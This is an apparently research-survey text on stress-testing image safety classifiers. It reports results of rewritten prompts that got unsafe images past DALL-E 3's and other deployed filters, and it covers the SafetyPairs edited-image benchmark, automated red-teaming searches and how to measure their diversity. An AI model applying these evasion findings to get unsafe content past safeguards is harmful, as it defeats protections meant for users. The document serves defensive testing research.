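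### From open generators to DALL-E 3

The main study used open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run. Xie and colleagues then tried the rewritten prompts on deployed systems, including DALL-E 3, Google's image generator Nano Banana and the video generators Sora and Veo 3, and found that the failures carried over. With DALL-E 3, rewriting raised the chance of getting an NSFW image from 0 to over 50%. In an earlier summary of the work, Xie reported an increase from 0 to over 44% for DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3.

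This tests the whole system, like the end-to-end figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5. According to OpenAI, DALL-E 3 launched in ChatGPT with text checks and an image classifier, and ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts, partly to make them comply with the rules. OpenAI had also removed the most explicit images from the generator's training data. The developer interface sometimes had different safeguards, so the same prompt could give different results there.

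For a system that makes one picture per request, the chance that the user receives an unsafe one is

P(unsafe image shown) = a × u × m

where a is the chance that the prompt passes the text checks, u is the chance that the generator then makes an unsafe picture, and m is the chance that the classifier misses it. A result of zero means only that at least one of the three is zero. Two invented explanations fit an increase from 0 to 54% equally well:

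| | Prompt passes text checks | Picture is unsafe | Classifier misses it | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, explanation 1 | 0% | 90% | 75% | 0% |
| Original prompts, explanation 2 | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten prompts | 90% | 80% | 75% | 54% |

Under the first explanation, the text checks stopped every original prompt, and the image classifier would have missed most of the pictures anyway. Rewriting got the prompts past the text checks without affecting the classifier's accuracy. Under the second explanation, which unlike the first is a context shift, the text checks made no difference, and rewriting the prompts made a previously perfect classifier perform poorly.

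The higher figure does imply a minimum miss rate for the classifier. A product of three probabilities can't be larger than any one of them, so if more than half of all requests led to an unsafe picture being shown, the classifier must have missed more than half of the unsafe pictures made from those prompts. This assumes one picture per request and one check per picture. At launch, DALL-E 3 responded to a flagged picture by submitting the prompt again, with the generator steered away from racy content. If the classifier also checked the second picture, a miss rate of about 29% could produce a 50% success rate. The minimum miss rate would also be lower if a prompt counted as successful when any of three attempts worked, since a success rate of 21% per attempt gives about 50% per prompt.

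The rewritten prompts probably exposed a serious weakness in DALL-E 3's image classifier, but the zero on the original prompts does not show that the classifier was reliable on them.

### Comparing success rates on deployed systems

Other published success rates for DALL-E 3 vary widely, partly because researchers count in different ways. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) lists one method with a reported rate of 85.71% and another with 31.33%, and notes that such figures use different categories, judges and denominators. It also checks common judges against human labels. On DALL-E 3's images, NudeNet flagged only 8% of the pictures that people had labelled explicit nudity. Another judge, InternVL2, flagged 79% of them, but about two thirds of all the pictures it flagged were not explicit according to the same labels.

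In one of their runs, a method called RPG-RT succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts, or 52%, according to NudeNet. A judge that the team had calibrated against human labels found three explicit images among 990 attempts, or 0.3%. The first figure counts prompts and the second counts attempts, so the drop doesn't measure NudeNet's errors alone. RPG-RT is a different method from Xie and colleagues' rewriter, so its results don't refute theirs. They do show that a success rate of about 50% means little unless the reader knows what judged the images and how many attempts each prompt had.

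Transfer can also fail completely, even when the generator stays the same. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two other kinds of prompt writer on a generator with a lenient moderation threshold, where 8.3% and 13.0% of their images counted as successes. With a strict threshold, both rates fell to 0%. A model trained against a lenient filter may learn to produce images that only just pass it, which a strict filter would block. The transfer to DALL-E 3 is notable because the rewriter had to get past safeguards it was not trained on, including an unpublished classifier.

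Transferring the rewriter to another generator tests whether the new system also draws the unsafe content in a context that its filter handles badly. Transferring the finished images to another classifier tests whether the two classifiers share errors. The second experiment is much easier to interpret because only the classifier changes. The exploration stage allows this comparison, since several classifiers can score the same 36,000 images.

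### Repeating the tests

Several of the deployed systems have since closed. OpenAI removed DALL-E 3 from the developer interface on May 12, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, two months before the study appeared in the ACL proceedings. OpenAI planned to retire DALL-E in ChatGPT on August 30, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*, and scheduled Sora 2's removal from the developer interface for September 24. Outside testers can therefore no longer check the system that showed the increase from 0 to over 50%, and its successor may have a different classifier, different text checks or both.

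Commercial classifiers change too. OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for removal in October 2026. A miss rate for "GPT-4o" or "Gemini" is reproducible only if the tester records the exact version, instructions and policy, and the company keeps that version available. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights of an open-weight generator or classifier can run the same version years later.

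## Editing one feature at a time in SafetyPairs

When a classifier passes an unsafe picture, it may have failed to recognise the unsafe part, or something else in the scene may have lowered its score. It's impossible to tell which from one picture, so in *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) edited unsafe pictures just enough to make them safe, then ran classifiers on both versions. A classifier that responds to the unsafe part should judge the two versions differently. Xie and colleagues instead studied context shifts, which change the harmless parts of a picture.

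A workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, accepted the SafetyPairs paper by Helbling and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Apple. Their program makes the pairs automatically, but it is not a complete search, because it doesn't use a classifier's errors on one picture to choose which picture to edit next.

### Why the edits run from unsafe to safe

Helbling and colleagues found that edits looked more realistic when they made an unsafe picture safe than when they added something unsafe to a harmless picture. Their explanation is that there are many ways to make a safe picture unsafe, while most unsafe pictures have only one unsafe feature, such as a weapon, so a small change to that feature is enough to make them safe. Realism matters because a classifier may react to an odd-looking picture for reasons unrelated to safety.

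Editing in this direction also means that the program creates no new harmful pictures and avoids requests that proprietary models may refuse. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) edited pictures in both directions to make training data, and used only open-weight models because of possible refusals.

A drawback is that someone has to collect the unsafe pictures first. Helbling and colleagues took theirs from the LlavaGuard dataset, and they name the supply of unsafe pictures with written explanations as the main limit on the method. If the dataset lacks some kind of unsafe picture, the method can't reveal that a classifier misses it. The unsafe pictures also came from the internet, not from an image generator, and the UnsafeBench results showed that error rates can differ between the two.

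### From source picture to checked pair

The program makes each pair in five steps:

1. **Source picture and reason.** It takes an unsafe picture, the policy, and a written reason why the picture breaks that policy.
2. **Caption.** A VLM describes the picture. It also receives the policy, so that the caption covers the relevant details.
3. **Edit instruction.** GPT-4o uses the caption, reason and policy to write one short sentence describing the smallest change that would make the picture comply. The change must leave the viewpoint and composition alone.
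4. **Edited picture.** FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor that follows written instructions, makes four versions with different seeds.
5. **Questions.** A language model writes about five yes-or-no questions with their expected answers. GPT-4o then answers the questions from the edited picture, and the program keeps the picture only if every answer matches.

If all four versions fail, the program tries again with a new instruction, up to three rounds in total.

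Suppose the source picture shows a pupil in a classroom with a handgun on the desk, and the edit replaces the gun with a calculator. Two questions check what should have changed. The answer should be no to whether there is a gun on the desk and yes to whether there is a calculator. Other questions check what should have stayed the same, such as whether a pupil is sitting at the desk, where the answer should be yes. An edited picture that still shows the gun fails the first question, and one that is missing the pupil fails the last. In one real case, the editor needlessly altered a flag elsewhere in the picture, and the check rejected the result.

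### Checking facts instead of safety

The questions used to select the pairs are about what the edited picture shows, such as whether there is a gun on a desk, not whether the picture is safe. That example requires only recognising an object, which is much easier than judging safety. The benchmark is meant to measure how well VLMs judge safety, so selecting the pairs by a VLM's safety verdict would create the same blind spot as a search loop that uses the classifier under test as its judge.

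Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, measured how much easier such questions are than safety judgments. They built 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in one and green in the other. Each pair comes with a request, such as whether the user can cross the road now, and the model judges whether the picture and request together are safe. Three VLMs answered a factual question about the edited region correctly for both pictures in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but gave the right safety verdict for both in only 15 to 28. Judging a picture together with a request may be harder than judging a picture alone, but the gap supports using factual questions as the check.

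Factual questions show that the editor followed the instruction, but not that the instruction made the picture safe. In one of the worked examples given to the language model, the instruction replaces a masked attacker's knife with a baseball bat, but he still corners a frightened man. The edited picture would pass because the questions check only that the knife is gone and the bat is there. It would still violate the policy, which forbids showing people engaged in violence. Five questions also can't cover everything in a picture. The researchers therefore reviewed the remaining edits themselves.

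### How many edits survived

The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22% of all edits were usable. Some source pictures produced several usable edits. The final benchmark has 1,510 distinct pairs in nine categories.

The whole process took about three days on four graphics processors, or roughly 11 minutes of processor time per finished pair. Each combination of attributes in the dog experiment by Le Coz and colleagues took about the same amount of processor time.

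The human review covered only edits that had passed the questions, so it doesn't show how many good edits the automatic check rejected. Rejecting good edits doesn't put wrong labels into the benchmark, but it wastes computing time and can affect which kinds of picture the benchmark contains. For example, an edit can pass only if GPT-4o, which is also one of the models under test, recognises what changed.

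Not every unsafe picture could be fixed. The LlavaGuard sample used for comparison had equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures, about 2,165 of each, so the 1,510 pairs cover at most about 70% of LlavaGuard's unsafe pictures. A picture with one offensive gesture is easier to fix with a small edit than a picture full of injured people.

### What eight models missed

Helbling and colleagues gave eight VLMs the policy and one picture at a time, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers "yes" and "no". No model exceeded 76% accuracy on either LlavaGuard or the pairs, and the best result on the pairs was 73.0%. Half the pictures in the pairs are unsafe, so a model that labeled every picture safe would score 50% on them.

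The table gives each model's results on LlavaGuard and then on the pairs, in percent. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision P and recall R. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures, the rate is R(1 − P)/P.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.3 / 73.0 | 69.9 / 64.2 | 19.4 / 18.1 |
| QwenVL (3B) | 72.9 / 69.9 | 67.4 / 61.7 | 21.6 / 21.9 |
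| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.3 / 67.1 | 51.2 / 43.6 | 16.7 / 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 70.9 / 67.0 | 55.3 / 47.0 | 13.5 / 13.0 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 67.9 / 64.3 | 46.8 / 37.1 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| QwenVL (7B) | 66.9 / 63.2 | 44.5 / 37.0 | 10.7 / 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 / 63.1 | 46.2 / 39.2 | 9.9 / 13.1 |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 62.5 / 57.9 | 31.6 / 20.9 | 6.6 / 5.0 |

Every model was less accurate on the pairs, by 3.3 points on average, and Helbling and colleagues conclude that the pairs are harder to classify. The difference doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. When they compared the performance of four open-weight models across all thresholds, scores were again lower on the pairs.

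The editing probably doesn't explain why the pairs were harder, though. Recall fell for all eight models, but recall depends only on the unsafe pictures, which nobody had edited. The false alarm rate, which depends on the edited pictures, fell for six of the eight. The models classified each picture separately, so a similar safe picture elsewhere in the benchmark couldn't have affected the results.

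The most likely explanation is that the process selected harder unsafe pictures, because a picture with a single small unsafe feature is both easier to fix and easier to miss. If all the unsafe pictures in the pairs come from the LlavaGuard sample, GPT-4o caught 39.2% of the sample's unsafe pictures that ended up in a pair and about 62% of those that didn't. The benchmark's lower scores are therefore evidence about which unsafe pictures the models miss, but they don't measure how much the editing itself causes mistakes.

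### Results for whole pairs

The advantage of pairs is that a tester can compare the two verdicts. There are four possible outcomes. GPT-4o's recall and false alarm rate don't determine how often each occurred, but they do set limits:

| Unsafe version | Safe version | Outcome | Share of GPT-4o's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Passed | Both right | 26–39% |
| Passed | Passed | Both judged safe | 48–61% |
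| Blocked | Blocked | Both judged unsafe | 0–13% |
| Passed | Blocked | Both wrong | 0–13% |

Across the models, the most common error by far was "both judged safe", followed by "both judged unsafe". "Both wrong" was the rarest, as one would expect, since removing a weapon should seldom make a picture look more dangerous.

*GuardianBench* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, summarises such outcomes with two measures. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with both verdicts right, and flip rate is the share with two different verdicts, whether both are right or both are wrong. Its pairs have the same scene and different instructions, but the measures work equally well for edited pictures. A classifier that passes everything has an accuracy of 50% but a pair accuracy and flip rate of zero. A high flip rate with low pair accuracy would mean the classifier reacts to the edit in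 the wrong direction.

Paired results can also help describe a failure region. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in whether someone is making an insulting gesture, and a classifier passes both versions in 80 of them. This shows that the classifier misses most of these unsafe pictures and that the gesture makes little difference to its output. An 80% miss rate on unpaired pictures would not show how little difference the gesture makes.

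### Why models give both versions the same verdict

Helbling and colleagues suspected that the visual encoder, the part of a VLM that turns a picture into numbers, contributed to the errors. They used LLaVA 1.5's CLIP encoder to measure the cosine similarity between the two versions of each picture. For comparison, they paired pictures from LlavaGuard with the most similar picture of the opposite label. The edited pairs were more similar on average, and LLaVA 1.5 made more errors on more similar pairs.

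For a simple classifier, the arithmetic shows why this could matter. If a picture's vector f(x) has length 1 and the head multiplies it by a weight vector w, the scores of two pictures x and x′ can differ by at most

‖w‖ × √(2 − 2 cos(f(x), f(x′)))

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With a cosine similarity of 0.80, the square root is 0.63. With a similarity of 0.95, it is 0.32, so the same head can separate the scores by only half as much. At a similarity of 1, the two pictures must get the same score.

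The link between similarity and errors doesn't prove that the encoder is at fault. Small edits leave pictures more alike, and small unsafe features may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as being less severe. One way to test this is to ask the model a factual question about the edited feature. If it answers correctly for both versions, the encoder must have passed on the difference.

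Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this for their pictures accompanied by requests. The three models judged an unsafe picture safe 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they answered the factual question about it correctly. The researchers traced the information through the models' layers and found that much of it was lost between the picture and the text that follows it. Strengthening that connection for the most relevant parts of the picture raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180. Poor encoding therefore explains only a minority of these models' misses, though the proportion could differ for a classifier that judges pictures alone.

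### Newer models and newer pairs

All eight VLMs tested in *SafetyPairs* date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on the same pairs. One reason may be that Apple's *SafetyPairs* repository has code for making pairs from LlavaGuard but no finished images. Anyone who runs the code will get somewhat different pairs, so their scores won't be directly comparable with the original ones.

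The closest evidence on newer models comes from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, who also tested two models from 2026, Gemma 4 (26B) and Muse Glimmer (30B). Of the 60 unsafe pictures with requests, Gemma 4 judged 32 safe and Muse Glimmer judged 24 safe. Gemma 4 answered the factual question correctly for 25 of its 32, and Muse Glimmer did so for 22 of its 24, so the newer models made the same kind of mistake as the older ones.

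Edited pictures are now common in safety tests for VLMs. *EviSafe* (2026), for instance, includes 903. In June 2026, *RedEdit*, an automated search over edits to unsafe pictures, also found high miss rates in image safety classifiers.

### What a pair isolates

Ideally, the two versions differ in only one feature, so any change in the classifier's score is caused by that feature. Real edits fall short of this in several ways.

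Replacing an object changes two things, since the classroom picture loses a gun and gains a calculator. If the score falls, the calculator may have contributed by making the scene look more like an ordinary lesson. Removing the gun and leaving an empty desk would better isolate the gun's effect, although the editor would have to fill in the part of the desk that the gun had covered.

An editor may also alter the rest of the picture, for example by smoothing textures or shifting colours. To test how much this matters, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues cut the edited region out of each new picture and pasted it into the original, so that the two pictures were identical outside a slightly enlarged outline of that region. The three models judged 27, 17 and 24 pairs correctly with the editor's full output, and 28, 15 and 23 with the pasted versions. Stray changes therefore made little difference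 to the totals, at least for these models and this editor.

In SafetyPairs, the safe picture in each pair is an edited version of the unsafe one. A classifier that could detect traces of editing would get every pair right without recognising anything unsafe. The eight VLMs had not trained on the pairs, so they could not have learned this shortcut, but a classifier trained on them could. Wu and colleagues edited in both directions partly so that edited pictures would appear under both labels.

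A tester can use a control to measure how much editing itself changes the score, much as OpenAI did when it pasted safe patches into safe pictures. Suppose a classifier scores the classroom picture at 0.80, and the score falls to 0.30 when the gun is removed. The tester has the same editor change the colour of the pupil's jumper in the original but keep the gun, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Editing alone accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.50 drop, and removing the gun accounts for the other 0.35.

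A pair's labels also depend on the policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana to make similar edits to about 60 unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard. People labelled both versions under five policies. Under the most permissive policy, none of the pictures were unsafe, so no edit changed a label. Under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss, 59% of all the pictures, originals and edits together, were unsafe. Only half of the pictures were originals, so at least 18% of the edited versions must have been unsafe under that policy. A classifier that blocks both versions may therefore be right under some policies.

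Small edits to objects can't test every part of a policy. LlavaGuard's policy permits weapons in a legal and safe setting and educational pictures of many subjects it otherwise forbids. Removing the gun from one image in a pair tests whether a classifier responds to guns, but testing whether the classifier can tell a threat from a museum display would require a gun in both images.

### Training classifiers on edited pairs

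Helbling and colleagues also used the pairs to train small classifiers. They took several image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, and trained a simple head on each encoder's output for every category of the policy. Each head used 2 to 32 training pictures per label. Adding safe, edited versions of the unsafe pictures improved F1 and AUC on LlavaGuard pictures held out from training.

This is probably because edited versions make accidental patterns less useful for predicting the label. Suppose a head trains on four unsafe pictures, three of them dark, and four safe pictures, one of them dark. Darkness then predicts the label fairly well, since 75% of the unsafe pictures are dark and only 25% of the safe ones are. Adding a safe version of each unsafe picture adds three dark pictures and one bright one, all labelled safe. Four of the eight safe pictures are now dark, so the gap between the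 two percentages halves from 50 points to 25. If the head trained only on the unsafe pictures and their edited versions, the gap would disappear.

Such coincidences are common when there are only a few pictures with each label, so pairs should help most in that case. Pairs are also useful for an encoder such as DINOv2, which doesn't process text and so can't use a written explanation of what makes a picture unsafe. The edited version provides that information visually.

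The training sets with edited pictures were larger than the original sets, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. The improvement can't have come from the classifier learning to treat edited pictures as safe, because the test pictures were unedited.

The benefit is less clear for larger models. Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL (7B) by reinforcement learning, once on LlavaGuard's ordinary training pictures and once with edited pairs made from them. The average score across their five policies was 45.59 with ordinary pictures and 49.43 with edited pairs. But the model had scored 48.68 before training, so ordinary pictures lowered its score and edited pairs raised it by only 0.75 points. The largest gain over ordinary pictures, 10.2 points, was on the policy under which every picture is safe, where the score is the share of pictures the model passes. The gains on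 the other four policies were between 0.7 and 2.8 points.

Wu and colleagues used a larger set of 10,115 pairs, but to train VLMs to answer users safely, not to classify pictures. Each pair combines one question with two pictures, only one of which makes the question unsafe to answer. Three VLMs trained on these pairs and other examples had average safety scores of 96.4 to 96.9 out of 100, which was 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than with the best of four other datasets.

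Wu and colleagues tested what the pairs contributed by retraining one of the three models without them. The retrained model had a worse tradeoff between giving safe answers and refusing harmless requests. The model also did worse when they kept the paired training but replaced the second picture with a random crop of the first. Cropping a picture usually doesn't change whether the question is safe to answer.

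## How the design choices differ and what they cost

SafetyPairs edits existing images, while most of the other searches write prompts and generate new images from them. The searches also differ in who judges the images, how they choose the next test and how much they spend.

| Search | What it varies | How it makes candidates | Judge | How it chooses the next test | Budget | Error it looks for |
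|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Coz and colleagues | Five named attributes | Prompt template and image generator | The prompt supplies the label | Highest predicted failure rate | About 300 combinations, 50 usable images each | Dogs the classifier misses |
| Sagar and colleagues | Rotation, darkness and colour | Changes to existing images | The image's known label | A program trained by reinforcement learning | 125 possible changes per image | Wrong category |
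| Chen and colleagues | 758 subjects and 437 attributes | Prompt template and image generator | A VLM | Highest predicted failure rate, skipping longer versions of failed descriptions | About 439,000 descriptions, 11 million images | Images that don't match the prompt |
| FLIRT, by Mehrabi and colleagues | Free text | A language model imitates examples | Two safety classifiers | Successful prompts can become examples | 1,000 prompts per run | Unsafe images |
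| *ART* | Free text within seven categories | A language model revises prompts on a VLM's advice | Six image classifiers | Each round revises the last prompt | 1,785 prompts per generator | Unsafe images from harmless-looking prompts |
| SAGE, by Liu and colleagues | Prompt wording or starting noise | Changes that follow the judge's gradients | Several classifiers, then people | The direction that most reduces the object's score | Up to ten search steps per prompt | Images without the named object |
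| Xie and colleagues | Context of unsafe content | Image generation, then a trained prompt rewriter | Images meant to be unsafe | One exploration stage, then training on the misses | 36,000 images in the first stage | Misses |
| Helbling and colleagues | One unsafe feature | Edits to existing images | Source labels, factual questions and the researchers | No use of the classifier's errors | Three days on four graphics processors | Misses and false alarms |

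Only the last two rows cover tests of models that classify images as safe or unsafe, so most of the evidence about the other design choices comes from related problems.

### Prompts and edits

A prompt can produce a scene that no dataset contains, but the generator fills in everything the prompt leaves out. Le Coz and colleagues noticed sunglasses in some of their beach pictures and umbrellas in some of the rainy ones. If the classifier fails more often on rainy pictures, the umbrellas may be the cause, and generating more images from the same prompt would repeat the problem.

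An edit can remove the umbrella from a picture and leave the rain, so a tester can check the two features separately. But every edit starts from an existing picture, so 10,000 edits of street scenes would not show how a classifier handles hospital scenes. Edits also fail often. A tester who wanted ten good edits for each of 20 suspicious descriptions would need more than 900 attempts at SafetyPairs' yield of about 22%. It therefore makes sense to use prompts to find suspicious descriptions and edits only to work out which feature causes the errors.

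### Named attributes and free text

With a fixed list of attributes, a tester knows how many combinations exist, which ones the search tried and which ones failed. A free-text search has no fixed number of combinations to measure coverage against. But a search limited to the list can't find a failure that depends on something the list leaves out.

Chen and colleagues found that their vocabulary covered 88% to 92% of the subjects and 91% to 96% of the attributes in four standard collections of captions and prompts. Two of those collections were also sources for the vocabulary, but coverage was similar on the other two. The team deliberately left out proper nouns. That would be a problem for testing a filter like Stable Diffusion's, because a search without names could not have described that filter's false alarms on pictures of Donald Trump.

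Free text can include names, but the search depends on its starting examples. Mehrabi and colleagues ran FLIRT with its scoring rule from four starting prompts, none of which produced an unsafe image, and the search still succeeded more than 40% of the time. With two that produced unsafe images, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

A free-text search can also keep repeating the same prompts. In a test on a version of Stable Diffusion with weak safety guidance, with BLOOM replacing FLIRT's original language model, the scoring rule succeeded on 86.6% of its prompts, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique.

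### One round or many

Xie and colleagues explored in a single round and then trained a model on the results, while FLIRT and Bayesian optimisation can adjust their search after every test. Exploring in one round saves time because the tester can generate all the images in parallel. ART's rounds take about 20 seconds each and must run in sequence.

Frequent updates help a search recover from a bad start, but only if it can return to options it has abandoned. Chen and colleagues' search can't return to them. It counts a description as a failure if the VLM's answers match the prompt less than 80% of the time, and then skips every longer version of that description. If the generator draws a subject correctly 85% of the time, the subject would still fail a 25-image test by chance about 16% of the time, and the search would skip an average of about 9,700 longer descriptions.

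A trained prompt rewriter can preserve mistakes from the exploration stage. If that stage includes few night scenes, the rewriter learns little about them, and using it more won't reveal the gap. The tester would have to explore again and retrain the rewriter.

In FLIRT's experiments, a search's success could depend heavily on its starting examples. Across three sets of starting examples, the success rate had a standard deviation of 26.7 points under the "last in, first out" rule, which keeps most of the examples, and 8.9 points under "first in, first out", which discards them all. Three sets are too few for a firm comparison, but one would expect this difference if keeping the examples made the result depend on them.

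To avoid early mistakes with fewer images, Le Coz and colleagues suggest testing each combination with about 20 images, then running about 200 on those that seem most prone to failure. Screening all 1,032 combinations and following up on the worst 100 would take 40,640 images, compared with 51,600 for their full grid. If the true failure rate is 30%, the estimate is typically off by about 10 percentage points with 20 images and 3 with 200, so the first pass should keep some combinations that look only moderately bad.

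### Measuring variety

A search that finds 500 misses may have found many weaknesses or the same one 500 times. The simplest measures of variety compare the wording of prompts. FLIRT measures the share of prompts that aren't exact repeats, so a prompt with one changed word counts as new. ART uses Self-BLEU, which measures how much each prompt's wording overlaps with the others, but synonyms can reduce the overlap without changing the scene.

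*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated prompt writing, also measures each prompt's distance from its starting prompt and from its nearest neighbour. The second distance can reveal near-duplicates that an average hides. But two very different prompts can produce nearly the same picture, and an image classifier receives only the picture, so a tester should also measure the variety of the images.

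One way to do this is to turn each image into a vector and average the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, over all pairs. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, also uses the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different items:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, each divided by the number of items. A set of 100 identical items scores 1, and a set of 100 items with zero similarity to each other scores 100.

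Other measures use a list of categories. Coverage is the number of categories with at least one failure. *ASPIRE* (2026), which also tests AI agents, uses the Gini-Simpson index to measure how evenly the failures are spread across categories. The index is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of failures in category k. It is the probability that two failures drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories.

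The table shows these measures for three invented sets of 100 misses, in which vectors are identical within each scene or style and have zero similarity otherwise.

| Set of misses | Mean distance | Vendi score | Categories covered, of 4 | Gini-Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of scene, 25 images each | 0.76 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 97 images of one kind, one of each other kind | 0.06 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.06 |
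| One kind of scene in four art styles, 25 images each | 0.76 | 4.0 | 1 | 0 |

Coverage gives the first two sets the same score, although the second is almost all one kind of scene. The distance measures score the third set the same as the first, even though it may show one failure in four styles. The styles reveal nothing new if the classifier misses the scene in all of them, but UnsafeBench found that a painted style can itself cause errors.

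*AutoPI* warns that surface edits can inflate distances between vectors, and uses the distances only as an independent check. Before comparing texts, it replaces the attacker's goal and the names and numbers in it with placeholders, so that the comparison reflects how the attacks work rather than what the attacker wants. A rough equivalent for images would be to remove the unsafe content from captions before comparing them, so that only differences in context count. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also warns that varied vectors don't necessarily mean varied attack styles or kinds of risk.

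The Gini-Simpson index can also overstate diversity. Failures spread evenly over only five of ten categories score 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.90. *ASPIRE* therefore also reports normalised Shannon entropy, which would be 0.70 out of 1 here.

A tester can instead have a program group similar failures and count the clusters, but the count depends on how similar the images in a cluster must be. A stricter setting can split one scene into several clusters because the lighting differs. Counting failed descriptions can also count the same weakness more than once. Chen and colleagues found that when a generator failed to draw a subject making one large movement, it often failed on other large movements by the same subject. Their 247,000 failed descriptions therefore represent far fewer separate weaknesses.

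Coverage and the Vendi score also tend to rise with the number of failures. A category that makes up 1% of failures has about a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 and a 99% chance in a sample of 500. *AutoPI* therefore compares methods using equal numbers of failures.

Measuring coverage can also be circular, because a search that writes its tests from a list of categories will cover that list. One practitioner interviewed in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published list of risks. The study concludes that defining diversity this way overlooks risks outside the list.

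Retraining the classifier is a stricter test of whether two groups of failures are distinct. If training on misses from one group also fixes most of the misses in the other, the two groups probably share a cause.

### Finding unseen kinds of harm

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested whether automated methods can find kinds of harm absent from their starting examples. They studied text rather than images. They used reader comments from a public dataset and tried to fool Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity.

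The comments had labels for five kinds of toxicity. The team held out each kind in turn and gave every method 25 toxic comments of other kinds. They then counted how many of the new comments fooled the classifier, how many belonged to the held-out kind, and how many did both. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged which kinds each new comment belonged to.

The table covers three methods. WordNet replaces words with synonyms, and Polyjuice uses a small language model to rewrite parts of a comment. Discover-Adapt prompts PaLM 2 to name another kind of toxicity and rewrite the comment to include it. Each cell gives the percentage of rewritten comments that the classifier misclassified, the percentage that contained the held-out kind of toxicity, and the percentage that met both conditions.

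| Held-out kind | WordNet | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 7.4 / 2.8 | 21.6 / 26.0 / 5.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0 / 16.0 / 0.0 | 46.2 / 8.1 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 14.1 / 3.5 |
| Insult | 16.0 / 24.0 / 0.0 | 35.1 / 5.1 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 18.5 / 3.6 |
| Obscene | 18.0 / 34.0 / 2.0 | 47.8 / 13.8 / 0.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 / 1.2 |
| Threat | 12.0 / 18.0 / 0.0 | 48.6 / 13.2 / 5.4 | 21.6 / 14.0 / 2.6 |

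Lal and colleagues conclude that even their best prompt-based method succeeded on an unseen kind of harm only 5% of the time. The rate is low largely because a comment had to both fool the classifier and be of the new kind. For identity attacks, 21.6% of Discover-Adapt's comments fooled the classifier and 26.0% were of the new kind, so about 5.6% would have done both if the two were independent.

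The true rate may be even lower, because PaLM 2 was only 76% to 86% accurate as a judge. It assigned between 10% and 34% of the comments made with WordNet synonym swaps to the held-out kind, although such swaps should rarely turn an insult into a threat. Some of the apparent novelty is therefore probably judge error, or toxicity that the original annotators missed. The estimates also come from repeated samples of 50 comments, so a rate of 5% means only two or three comments per sample.

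Identity attacks made up 13.4% of the results when PaLM 2 looked for other kinds of toxicity in the starting comment, and 26.0% when the team instead sampled five kinds from a list of 25 that PaLM 2 had suggested. A common error was to paraphrase the original comment.

"Unseen" here means only that the starting examples did not include that kind of toxicity. PaLM 2 had already learned about threats and insults in training, so finding a kind of harm that nobody had named would probably be harder. But PaLM 2 is now an old model, and a current one might do better at the original task.

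No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this test with images. The closest may be *Going PLACES* (2026), in which people tested an image generator for harms specific to their region and culture. They could report harms outside the four listed types by choosing "other" and describing them, but the search was manual and targeted a generator rather than a safety classifier.

An image version of the test by Lal and colleagues could hold out a context instead of a kind of harm. A tester might remove all night scenes from the starting images, run the search, and count how many of the new images are unsafe night scenes the classifier misses. This would test whether a search can discover a new context shift.

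### From single failures to a tested region

A list of missed images is more useful when the tester can describe what the images have in common. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of methods for finding such descriptions. "Slice-then-tag" methods cluster the images the model got wrong and then describe each cluster. "Tag-then-slice" methods first label images with attributes and then look for attributes associated with high error rates.

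*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups images by content and by the classifier's errors. Because it represents images and text as vectors in the same space, it can then describe each group in words. It produced the exact name of the group in 35% of test settings. Some of the other descriptions may have been close, but a tester can't assume that a plausible description is correct. Tags are easier to interpret, but the tagger has to recognise the attribute that matters.

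Clustering also can't find a group that is missing from the dataset. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) avoids this limit by testing the classifier on written descriptions instead of images, then using real images to check the descriptions it handles worst. The method takes little compute, but it requires a classifier that works on vectors from a space shared by text and images. Q16 and Stable Diffusion's filter both use CLIP, which provides such a space, so a tester could try the method on them before generating any images.

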